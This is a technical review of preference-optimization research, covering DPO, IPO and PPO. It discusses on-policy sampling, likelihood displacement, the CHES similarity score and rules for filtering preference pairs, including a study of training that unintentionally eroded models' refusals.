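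Their simplest test was a bandit problem, a task with a single decision and an immediate reward. The model takes one token from a vocabulary of 100 as input and generates ten tokens, each of which has a known score. They used two reward functions, one that gives the highest scores to tokens the reference model rarely generates and one that gives them to tokens it is already very likely to generate. For the same total number of samples, drawing small batches often from the latest model led to faster learning and higher rewards than drawing large batches rarely. The difference was much smaller when the reference model already gave the best tokens high probability.

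The second set of experiments used language models and artificial rewards based on response length, so the researchers could check the true reward at any time. In the first task, shorter responses were always better. In the second, the best length was 203, the dataset average. The third also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data were cut to random, mostly short lengths, which made the data unlike the reference model's own output. Fresher samples helped PPO in the first and third tasks but made little difference in the second, where the reference model already produced responses of the target length.

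Tajwar and colleagues' third test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. The reference model, Pythia-1.4B, generated two responses to each prompt, and a reward model labeled them. Fresher samples again led to higher rewards, this time with two methods simpler than PPO. Reusing samples did less harm than waiting longer to refresh them. In the length experiments, PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because samples that have become too outdated don't affect its updates.

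Combining on-policy sampling with a negative gradient also worked better than using either alone. In the two tasks that rewarded short responses, on-policy DPO with pairs ranked by a reward model learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy supervised methods. All methods did about equally well on the average-length task. In the bandit problem, on-policy IPO beat both offline IPO and a supervised method with fresh samples. Tajwar and colleagues explain that sampling supplies responses from across the model's range, and the negative gradient then moves probability among them quickly. The AlpacaFarm experiments tested sampling and the negative gradient separately, so the evidence for combining them comes from the bandit and length tasks.

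They describe both ingredients as mode-seeking, which means that training concentrates probability on some good responses rather than raising all of them. Suppose two good responses and one bad one have current probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68, and ideal probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Supervised training toward the ideal changes their logits in proportion to +0.15, +0.43 and −0.58. The mode-seeking objective that on-policy reinforcement learning optimizes changes them in proportion to +0.46, +0.08 and −0.54. Both lower the bad response's logit at a similar rate, but the mode-seeking objective raises the good response that the model already writes often much more than the one it rarely writes.

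### Preferred responses that the model wrote itself

Tajwar and colleagues also tracked likelihoods in the bandit problem, where they drew both responses in every pair from the reference model and trained with IPO. With few prompts, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. As the number of prompts grew, both became less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the training data.

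This is direct evidence that drawing pairs from the starting model does not prevent displacement. In Rafailov and colleagues' explanation, developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. That does not fit here because both responses came from the same source. With more prompts, more pairs update the same parameters, so an update that raises the likelihood of one preferred response is more likely to be counteracted by an update from another pair.

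Tajwar and colleagues saw different trends in two larger experiments with offline DPO. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, preferred and rejected responses both lost probability throughout training. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, preferred responses gained probability and rejected ones lost it. Many UltraFeedback pairs combine responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses differ more in content. The researchers believe this difference and the larger model let DPO raise the probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the rejected one.

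AlpacaFarm's pairs came from the reference model, while UltraFeedback's mostly came from other models. If sampling from the model's own distribution were enough to protect preferred responses, we would expect the opposite result. But the comparison is weak evidence about the cause, because the runs differed in model family, size, dataset and earlier fine-tuning as well as in how similar the responses were.

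A theoretical result in the same paper supports their explanation. If the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses have an inner product of zero or less, a negative gradient makes the preferred response at least as likely as training without one would. The same inner product, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, determines displacement for a single pair in Razin and colleagues' formula. Two responses from one model to one prompt often have much in common, which tends to make the inner product positive. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, where most on-policy pairs were two refusals, displacement was catastrophic.

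These likelihoods were all measured on pairs that came from the current model only at the start of training. Tajwar and colleagues ran DPO with pairs continually regenerated from the current model, but they report its rewards, not the likelihoods of its preferred responses.

### Sampling quality

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) later made a more optimistic prediction for responses that do not affect each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* compares how often a response wins with how often the model's probabilities imply it should. One DPO step makes the response more likely if the actual rate is higher and less likely if it is lower. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so the implied rate is one half for every response. A response that wins three of four comparisons therefore gains probability until its implied rate reaches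 75%, and a response that appears once and wins should never lose probability.

Real models share parameters between responses, and the theorem leaves this out. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response and a similar response gained probability and the rejected response lost some. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similar meanings among responses in different pairs. Adding prompts had the same effect in Tajwar and colleagues' bandit problem. Interference between pairs cannot be the only cause of displacement, since Razin and colleagues also found it when they trained on a single prompt.

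Kim and colleagues also analyze best-of-K sampling, in which a reward function picks the best of K responses to compare with another random sample. They use a simple linear model that produces numbers instead of text. Best-of-K sampling gives a stronger training signal when the model is far from the target. Once the model is close, curvature in the loss helps it settle quickly, but best-of-K sampling then gives at most about three quarters of the curvature that two random samples would.

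One experiment with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with a model trained on the original data. The model from a second round won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6% against the original. These win rates show modest gains in quality but do not measure whether preferred responses stayed likely.

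Theory predicts that preferred responses become more likely under one hybrid schedule. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) considers keeping the preferred responses fixed while the current model generates new rejected ones. If training lowered the likelihood of random samples from the model, all weighted equally, the updates would cancel on average, because each response would be lowered in proportion to how often the model generates it and the probabilities must still add up to one. Training would then be close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which makes them more likely, but their quality would limit how good the model can become. The updates do not cancel in this way for best-versus-worst pairs, because the worst of several samples is not a random sample.

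*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee about how accurately the model, after each round, predicts preferences between that round's responses. The average squared error of these predictions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pairs. Like the DPO loss, the predictions depend only on the difference between two log probabilities, so the guarantee can hold even if preferred responses become less likely.

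### Rounds that feed on their own output

Repeating the loop creates a feedback effect, since each model determines the data for the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this mainly for IPO, because its solution has a simple formula, and reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. They treat each response as having a probability that training can set freely. After round t, the new probability of response i is

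$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\;\exp\big(b\,W_t(i)\big)$$

Here W_t(i) is the probability that response i beats a response drawn from the current sampling mix. A fraction λ of that mix comes from the current model, and the rest comes from a fixed source. α sets how far the reference follows the current model, from 0 (frozen) to 1 (fully refreshed). A larger b makes the update more aggressive, as a smaller β does in DPO.

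Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, b is 5, and the model starts with equal probabilities for both. A's chance of winning is always 0.1 higher than B's, so each round puts the log odds of A 0.5 above their value in the reference. With a frozen reference, the model settles at 62% for A. With α at 0.5, it settles at 73%. With a fully refreshed reference, the additions accumulate, and after ten rounds A has a probability of 99.3%, even though the preference was mild and the labels contain no errors.

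Chen and colleagues prove that this happens generally when preferences follow a consistent order in which wider gaps in rank mean stronger preferences. If the reference is fully refreshed, all probability eventually moves to the top response. If it is only partly refreshed, the final model is more concentrated when bλ/(1 − α) is larger.

Preferences can also run in a circle, for instance when different people care about different qualities. The model may then chase one response after another without settling. In a symmetric cycle of three responses, where each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, this happens if

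$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

A fully refreshed reference always meets this condition if any samples come from the current model. Smaller updates, a fixed anchor and some data from other sources all make oscillation less likely.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables of four responses each from ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset. They simulated 3,000 rounds on 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. On average, stronger feedback produced larger oscillations in the tables with cycles and more concentrated distributions in the consistently ordered ones. The simulations did not train a language model, and developers rarely run more than a few rounds.

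Other analyses treat what looks like the same process as a success. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that iterative DPO with a refreshed reference moves closer to the optimal model in every round if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In Kim and colleagues' linear model, t rounds with a refreshed reference give the same result as one round with β divided by t. The average output approaches the target while the variation around it shrinks toward zero. Developers want this reduced variation for a math problem with one right answer, but it removes good alternatives for open-ended requests.

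Repeated rounds can therefore make a preferred response less likely. A response preferred over a poor alternative in the first round may be rejected for a better one in the third, and its probability should then fall. This displacement is benign in Razin and colleagues' sense.

### Measurements during on-policy training

Few researchers have measured the likelihood of preferred responses while regenerating the pairs. Most recent papers that report this likelihood in detail use fixed pairs, including papers by Sasaki and Sato and by Pipano and colleagues. *Gradient-Gated DPO*, which also uses fixed pairs, found that preferred and rejected responses can both lose probability in Pythia-410M.

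Pang and colleagues' first round comes closest to a detailed test in language models of whether regenerating pairs keeps preferred responses likely. The current model had just written nearly all the responses, but training then continued for up to 5,000 updates on the same pairs. The table compares plain DPO with their modified loss after this round.

| Task | Preferred log probability, plain DPO | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, plain DPO | Accuracy, extra supervised term |
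|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Fell | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Barely rose | 77.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Barely rose | 12.5% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

Fresh starting pairs did not reliably make preferred responses more likely. Under plain DPO, the direction of the change in likelihood was also a poor predictor of accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K improved by six points even though preferred responses became less likely, and accuracy on MATH did not improve even though they became slightly more likely. The supervised term raised both likelihood and accuracy on all three tasks.

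Other developers add this term when they run DPO in rounds. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling language models, describes it as a way to stop good responses from losing probability. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, the model generates new pairs in every round, and the loss with this term also outperformed plain DPO.

A related failure occurs outside language modeling. *PrefPI* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise, and draws a new batch from the current model in every iteration. Plain DPO was unstable in this setting. It could reduce the loss by making the model worse at reconstructing rejected trajectories without improving it on preferred ones. Keeping buffers of earlier samples and reference models made training much more stable. Reconstruction error is not log probability,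 but the example shows that new samples alone do not stop DPO from relying on pushing down rejected samples.

Measuring displacement is also harder when the pairs keep changing. Razin and colleagues' definition compares the same responses before and after training, whereas the average likelihood in an online training log covers different responses at every step. That average can stay level or rise because the latest model assigns high probability to the responses in each new batch, even as earlier preferred responses lose probability. To detect that loss, researchers would have to save the pairs from each round and score them again with later versions of the model.

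## How are pairs that are too similar found, and what does removing them do?

A developer who samples both responses from the same model will get many pairs in which the two responses are nearly alike. Razin and colleagues derived a score that ranks pairs by how much displacement each is expected to cause. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

### The CHES score

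Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The higher the score, the more the preferred response's log probability should fall.

Razin and colleagues obtained this formula by setting every coefficient in Theorem 3 to one, so that the inner products add up to inner products of the summed embeddings. Each coefficient in the theorem is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions. A prediction error is a vector with a 1 for the next token and 0s elsewhere, minus the model's predicted probabilities. Across three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

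CHES is a shortcut that loses some information. It fully counts tokens the model is almost certain of, while the theorem gives them almost no weight because their prediction error is close to zero. CHES also leaves out the unembeddings and the influence of other pairs in the dataset. For one-token responses, the score is always zero because both embeddings come from the prompt alone, so it doesn't distinguish a pair like "No" over "Never" from "Yes" over "No".

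Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the preferred response's embeddings sum to (2, 1), which has squared length 5. If the rejected response's embeddings sum to (3, 1), the inner product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If they instead sum to (0, 2), the inner product is 2 and the score is −3. DPO should lower the preferred response's likelihood more in the first pair.

CHES equals ⟨H_w, H_l − H_w⟩, so it is positive when the rejected sum extends further than the preferred sum in the preferred sum's direction. An exact copy of the preferred response would score 0, less than the 2 for (3, 1), so CHES does not measure similarity in the everyday sense. The score also depends on which response the judge chose. If (3, 1) were preferred and (2, 1) rejected, it would be 7 − 10 = −3.

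### The effect of length

Longer rejected responses tend to score higher because the hidden embeddings of different responses usually have a positive inner product in current models. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of these products are positive. Each extra token in the rejected response therefore usually increases the first term of the score, while the second term stays the same.

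In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, a pair with n_w preferred tokens and n_l rejected tokens scores n_w(n_l − n_w). A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 10,000, and reversing the lengths would give −20,000.

The example pairs from Razin and colleagues follow this pattern. In one of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the dispreferred response has 16 tokens and no recipe. In one of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs, both responses are tutorials on braiding hair. The preferred one has 268 tokens and the dispreferred one has 564.

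A filter based on this score would mostly keep pairs in which the longer response won, and could teach the model to write at greater length. For filtering, Razin and colleagues therefore replace each sum with an average over the response's tokens:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y_w,y_l) = \Big\langle \frac{H_w}{n_w}, \frac{H_l}{n_l}\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \frac{H_w}{n_w}\Big\rVert^2$$

If the sum (2, 1) came from two tokens and the sum (3, 1) from four, the averages are (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). Their inner product is 0.875 and the squared length of the first average is 1.25, so the score is −0.375. The pair had a positive score before only because the rejected response was longer. The theorem does not include this division by length, so the normalized score is a practical adjustment with less theoretical support.

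### Does the score predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested the original score on 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm's 9,691 human-labeled pairs, with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They ranked the pairs by CHES separately for each model. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO on each subset for one pass (16 updates) and measured how the average log probability of the preferred responses changed.

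On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model. Preferred responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

In the same test, two other measures did not predict which subsets would show displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. In almost all subsets chosen using these measures, preferred responses became more likely, and the few declines were small.

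Pal and colleagues' finding may still hold for the pairs they studied, which differed in only a few tokens. Most pairs in ordinary datasets differ in many more. Edit distance also ignores how the model represents the differences. By that measure, "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" are close, while two polite refusals may be far apart because they share hardly any words.

The subsets selected by the other measures presumably mixed pairs with high and low CHES scores, and on average they showed little or no displacement. Displacement over a short run on UltraFeedback therefore seems to come from a limited share of the pairs.

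Length may confound this test. The original score depends heavily on the difference in length between the two responses, but Razin and colleagues did not include that difference among the alternatives. A simple token count might have predicted part of the same ranking. This is also plausible under the squeezing account, because a longer rejected response has more tokens for DPO to push down.

### The refusal experiment

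Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement does harm in a realistic setting, and whether filtering prevents it. They used SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. The two chat models they tested, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these requests. They kept 435 of the benchmark's 450 basic prompts, about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

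Each model generated two responses to every prompt at temperature 1. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred over non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose between them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Each model was then trained with DPO for one pass over its own pairs.

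The loss fell as expected, but the models refused less often. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written two almost identical refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

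Likelihood displacement explains this result. Training lowered the probability of the dispreferred refusal, which also lowered the probability of the preferred one because the model represents the two similarly, and some of the lost probability went to compliant answers. The common trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result, because refusing was the only goal and the data contained nothing to preserve helpfulness. PairRM's ranking of refusals did not cause it either, since choosing randomly between responses of the same kind gave similar results.

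The size of the drop may depend on the training settings. Razin and colleagues considered five learning rates and used the largest one that left the loss lower after training than before.

### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three changes to the training. The first kept all the pairs and added a supervised term to the loss. The second replaced the pairs with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal and a non-refusal written by various other models and labeled by people. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores.

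The table lists the average change in the preferred responses' log probability on the training sets, over three runs, with the effect on refusals.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not drop |
| DPO, 5% with lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

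Filtering improved the model's behavior without stopping displacement. With filtering, preferred responses still lost most of the log probability they lost under plain DPO in Gemma-2B-IT, and more than half of it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reduction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs of plain DPO was 22.1. IPO showed the same pattern, with drops of 45.9 and 29.2 after filtering. The supervised term stopped displacement but raised refusals less than filtering did.

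These results make sense if filtering changed where the probability went. In a pair with one refusal and one compliant answer, training makes compliance less likely. The preferred refusal can still lose probability, but that probability probably goes to other refusals, which serve the purpose equally well. Displacement would then have changed from catastrophic to benign. Razin and colleagues did not trace the probability directly, so this is an inference from the refusal rates. The averages for the filtered data may also include preferred responses from pairs that the filter had removed.

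The three alternatives also differed in more than their data. Training on the gold pairs used a learning rate of 0.000001, a fifth of the rate for the others. Razin and colleagues gave the supervised term an advantage by trying three weights for it and keeping the one that produced the most refusals on the training prompts. The filtered data received much less training, since one pass over 370 pairs in batches of 32 takes 12 updates, while 18 pairs do not fill one batch.

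A model that trains less has less opportunity to get worse, so a control with 18 randomly chosen pairs would have been useful. But less training cannot explain why refusals became more frequent.

Razin and colleagues found similar benefits when they kept up to 15% of the data, or about 55 pairs. When they kept more, refusal rates dropped, as they had after training on the full dataset.

### Would simpler labels do the same job?

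The judge had already labeled every response in this experiment as a refusal or a non-refusal. A developer could use those labels to drop all pairs with two responses of the same kind, without using embeddings. The CHES ranking for Llama-3-8B-Instruct largely matches this rule, since pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals. In both cases, refusal rates dropped about as much as with the full dataset. Displacement alone explains the drop less convincingly for pairs of non-refusals, because the probability that compliant answers lose could just as well go to refusals, and CHES does not predict where it goes.

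They did not report training on all the mixed pairs alone, which would have been the direct comparison. Their figures give a rough upper limit on the number of such pairs. A mixed pair contains one refusal, and a pair of refusals contains two. If 74.4% of all responses are refusals and at least 70% of prompts have two refusals, then mixed pairs make up at most 2 × (74.4 − 70) = 8.8% of the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or about 33 pairs. The same calculation for Gemma-2B-IT gives at most 21%, or about 78 pairs. These limits are approximate because the refusal rates come from responses sampled at temperature 0.7 and the pairs from responses sampled at temperature 1.

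By this estimate, if Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 33 mixed pairs, the strictest filter kept only about half of them. The 15% filter still worked, although it must have kept at least 20 same-kind pairs. A few similar pairs therefore seem to do little harm when there are enough distinct ones. Selecting by label would probably have done about as well in this experiment and might have kept more useful data.

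The results with gold pairs support this. All of these pairs had mixed labels, and the preferred responses became more likely even without CHES filtering. But the responses came from other models and the training used a lower learning rate, so the mixed labels may not be the reason.

Safety researchers have since used filters of this simpler kind. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes two rules based on a risk score for each response. The first keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by more than a set margin, which removes most pairs of refusals, since both responses are safe. The second requires the preferred response itself to be safe. Without it, a pair with a harmful answer and a much more harmful one would pass the first rule and teach the model to prefer the less harmful answer. The stated reason for the margin is that small safety differences give weak or misleading signals.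 This is close to Razin and colleagues' concern but does not involve embeddings.

Labels like these require categories that someone can name in advance. Responses to most general requests don't divide into categories like refusal and compliance, so a score computed from the model itself would be more useful for those requests.

### What filtering throws away

Discarding 85% to 95% of the data did little harm in the refusal experiment, because the model had refused most of the discarded prompts twice and had little left to learn from them. Razin and colleagues left open whether CHES filtering would improve models in general instruction tuning, where displacement may often be harmless.

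Filtering could be harder to apply to mathematics, where a correct solution and a wrong one often share most of their steps. A filter might remove exactly the pairs that isolate a single mistake. Filtering could also be more valuable there, because Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few answers are correct and nearly all the alternatives are wrong. Their experiments with CHES did not test mathematical reasoning separately.

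Two groups keep similar pairs but train on them differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO only on pairs with clearly different quality ratings. For the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal ratings, it uses supervised training on the preferred response, which has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected response. With Llama-3-8B, this gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping those pairs. However, the pairs were selected by rating, and two equally good responses can be very different texts.

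*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that CHES filtering also removes useful comparisons, and proposes ComPO, a method for learning from them. ComPO makes many small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. A change that makes both responses less likely fails this check, though it can still lower the DPO loss.

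ComPO improved several families of models, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement. This does not show that pairs with high CHES scores are useful, because ComPO selects pairs to which the reference model gives similar likelihoods. Two unrelated responses can have similar log probabilities, such as −80 and −81, and two near-copies can have very different ones if one contains a rare word.

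Developers could also avoid some of the waste by choosing better pairs from the start. Razin and colleagues suggest drawing several candidate responses, possibly from different models, and using CHES to select distinct ones. If each response refused independently with probability 0.744, eight samples would contain at least one non-refusal 91% of the time, compared with 45% for two. The real gain would be smaller because the model refuses some prompts almost every time. If samples were independent, both responses in a pair would be refusals for 55% of prompts, but Razin and colleagues observed 70% or more.

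The most distinct pair may not be the best one to train on, because responses can differ in length, layout or language without differing in quality, and CHES does not separate these differences from the ones that matter. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that favors pairs with large differences in the desired qualities and few irrelevant differences. Datasets that scored higher on this measure generally led to better models. Choosing the highest-scoring pair from all combinations of the available responses also improved results on three general benchmarks over existing training sets.

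### Do the scores go out of date?

CHES depends on the model's hidden embeddings, which change during training. The theorem behind it describes the change in log probability at one moment, using the embeddings at that moment. A score computed before training may therefore become less accurate as training continues.

Two responses that the model represents differently at the start of training might become more alike later, or the reverse. The existing tests are too short to measure this. The validation runs lasted 16 updates at a learning rate of 0.0000001, and the filtered refusal dataset was too small for more than one update per pass. Offline DPO on a large dataset can take thousands of updates.

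Regenerating pairs from the current model solves part of the problem, because new pairs need new scores anyway. Scoring them takes an extra pass over the new pairs, which is practical once per round but less so every few updates.

Filters can also run during training. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) describes DTV, a method that values each preference pair by its gradient as training proceeds. The paper compares DTV with simpler filters that remove 5% or 10% of the pairs each time gradients are accumulated for an update, either at random or by smallest DPO reward margin. Filtering during training can take changes in the model into account, but none of these methods uses CHES. The experiments measure how accurately Qwen2.5-1.5B ranks pairs it has not trained on. That accuracy can improve while both responses lose probability, so an improvement is not evidence that displacement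 has decreased.

### Later use

Later papers have adopted the explanation more readily than the score. *DPO-Shift* (2025), for example, names similarity in meaning between the two responses as an important cause of displacement. This claim is looser than Razin and colleagues' account, which concerns the model's vectors rather than the meaning of the texts.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent recipe in which a judge model scores several responses to each prompt, and the developers pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They drop a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, so that the model does not learn to favor a particular length. For safety prompts, the judge scores responses from 1 to 5. When the samples include an unsafe answer, pairing the extremes makes it less likely that both responses are equally safe refusals.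 But if every sample is a refusal, the highest and lowest scores may be close or identical, and the two responses can't differ greatly in length either, because the length filter drops such pairs.

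## Which filters improve general answer quality?

Razin and colleagues built their CHES filter to limit displacement and tested it on refusals. Most other work on filtering preference pairs aims to improve general answers, and usually ranks pairs by the reward gap between the two responses. The findings conflict. Some groups improve their models by keeping pairs with large gaps, one by keeping pairs with small gaps, and another finds that moderate gaps work best.

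Part of the difficulty is that two responses can be similar in wording, in the model's internal representations or in reward, and similar in one of these but not another. The entries for representations below are guesses because representations depend on the model.

| Pair | Wording | Representations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112" | Nearly identical | Probably alike | Far apart, if a program checks the answer |
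| Two polite refusals with few words in common | Different | Probably alike | Close |
| A good sonnet and a good limerick on the same subject | Different | Probably different | Close |

### Opposite ends of one ranking

Three of the competing rules use nearly the same number. They take a selector model, train it with DPO, and compute for each pair the implicit reward gap

$$g = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

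Here Δ compares the selector's log probabilities after DPO with those before it. A large positive g means the selector clearly agrees with the label. If g is negative, the selector favors the rejected response.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs with large gaps. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a selector on each half and uses it to score the other half. They do this three times and keep the pairs with the lowest average score. The score is the validation loss, −log σ(βg), which falls as the gap g grows, so these are largely the pairs with the biggest gaps.

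Gao and colleagues found that training on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% with plain DPO to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. On Arena-Hard, the two models improved from 10.4% to 17.0% and from 15.9% to 24.1%, respectively. The plain DPO figures came from an earlier paper, but the easier pairs also gave better results in Gao and colleagues' own runs with matched settings, for all four models they tried. Shuffling those pairs worked about as well as sorting them from easy to hard, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard ones. The paper reports the trained model's confidence in its own generated answers, which is little evidence of whether preferred responses stayed likely.

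In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) do the reverse and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest g. They argue that the model learns most from these pairs because DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−βg). But the weight depends on the gap in the model being trained, not the one used to select the pairs. The model being trained starts out identical to its reference, so every pair starts with the same weight.

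The ranking also uses signed values, so it puts pairs with negative gaps first, even though Qi and colleagues call such pairs undesirable. In these pairs, the selector scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. If more than 10% of the pairs in the dataset have negative gaps, every pair the selector keeps will have one.

The rule still worked modestly well. Qi and colleagues used it to select subsets of four datasets, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, on them. They measured only final quality, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The selected subsets beat random ones of the same size by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. Compared with training on the full dataset, results ranged from a tie on UltraFeedback (18.41% against 18.44%) to a gain of 2.4 points on Skywork, a dataset of synthetic preferences.

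### Requiring two scorers to agree

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favor pairs with large margins because of label noise. If a judge's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it reverses a true margin of 0.5 about 31% of the time, but a true margin of 3 only about 0.1% of the time. Deng and colleagues show that such noise shrinks the learned reward parameters toward zero, and argue that selecting large-margin pairs offsets the shrinkage.

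Their method, BeeS, combines the implicit gap with the margin from an external reward model. The implicit selector is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS converts each margin m into a rough probability that the label is right, then combines the two:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The clip function raises margins below L to L and lowers margins above U to U. L is −2, and U depends on the data. If U were 8, two margins of 6 would give p = 0.8 each and P = 0.94. Margins of 6 and 0 would give P = 0.5, and margins of 6 and −2 would give P = 0, so a low margin from one scorer can exclude a pair that the other scores highly.

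Deng and colleagues compared selection rules by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
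| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Largest reward-model margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |

Each scorer alone did worse than random selection on one dataset, while BeeS was best or close to it on all three. In tests with larger models, BeeS kept 6,000 pairs, or 10% of the data. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% for all of UltraFeedback and 12.3% for a random tenth. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on pairs of its own responses, reached 36.4%, compared with 32.3% for the full set and 31.5% for a random tenth. Shorter training does not explain these gains, because the random subsets were the same size and scored lower. Deng and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

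Large reward margins do not prevent displacement, even of the catastrophic kind. In one experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained for two passes on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large margins, with β lowered from 0.1 to 0.01. The log probability of preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The model sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or a single pass made the fall smaller.

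### How large a gap is enough?

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger score gap between the preferred and rejected responses helps only up to a point. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score responses from 0 to 9, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on separate sets of pairs with different gaps. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.29 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, they beat pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 11.8 points.

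He et al. suggest that wide gaps make the comparison too easy and lead to overfitting. Squeezing is another possible reason. With a gap of 4 or more, the rejected response scores at most 5, and the model may rarely write a response that poor.

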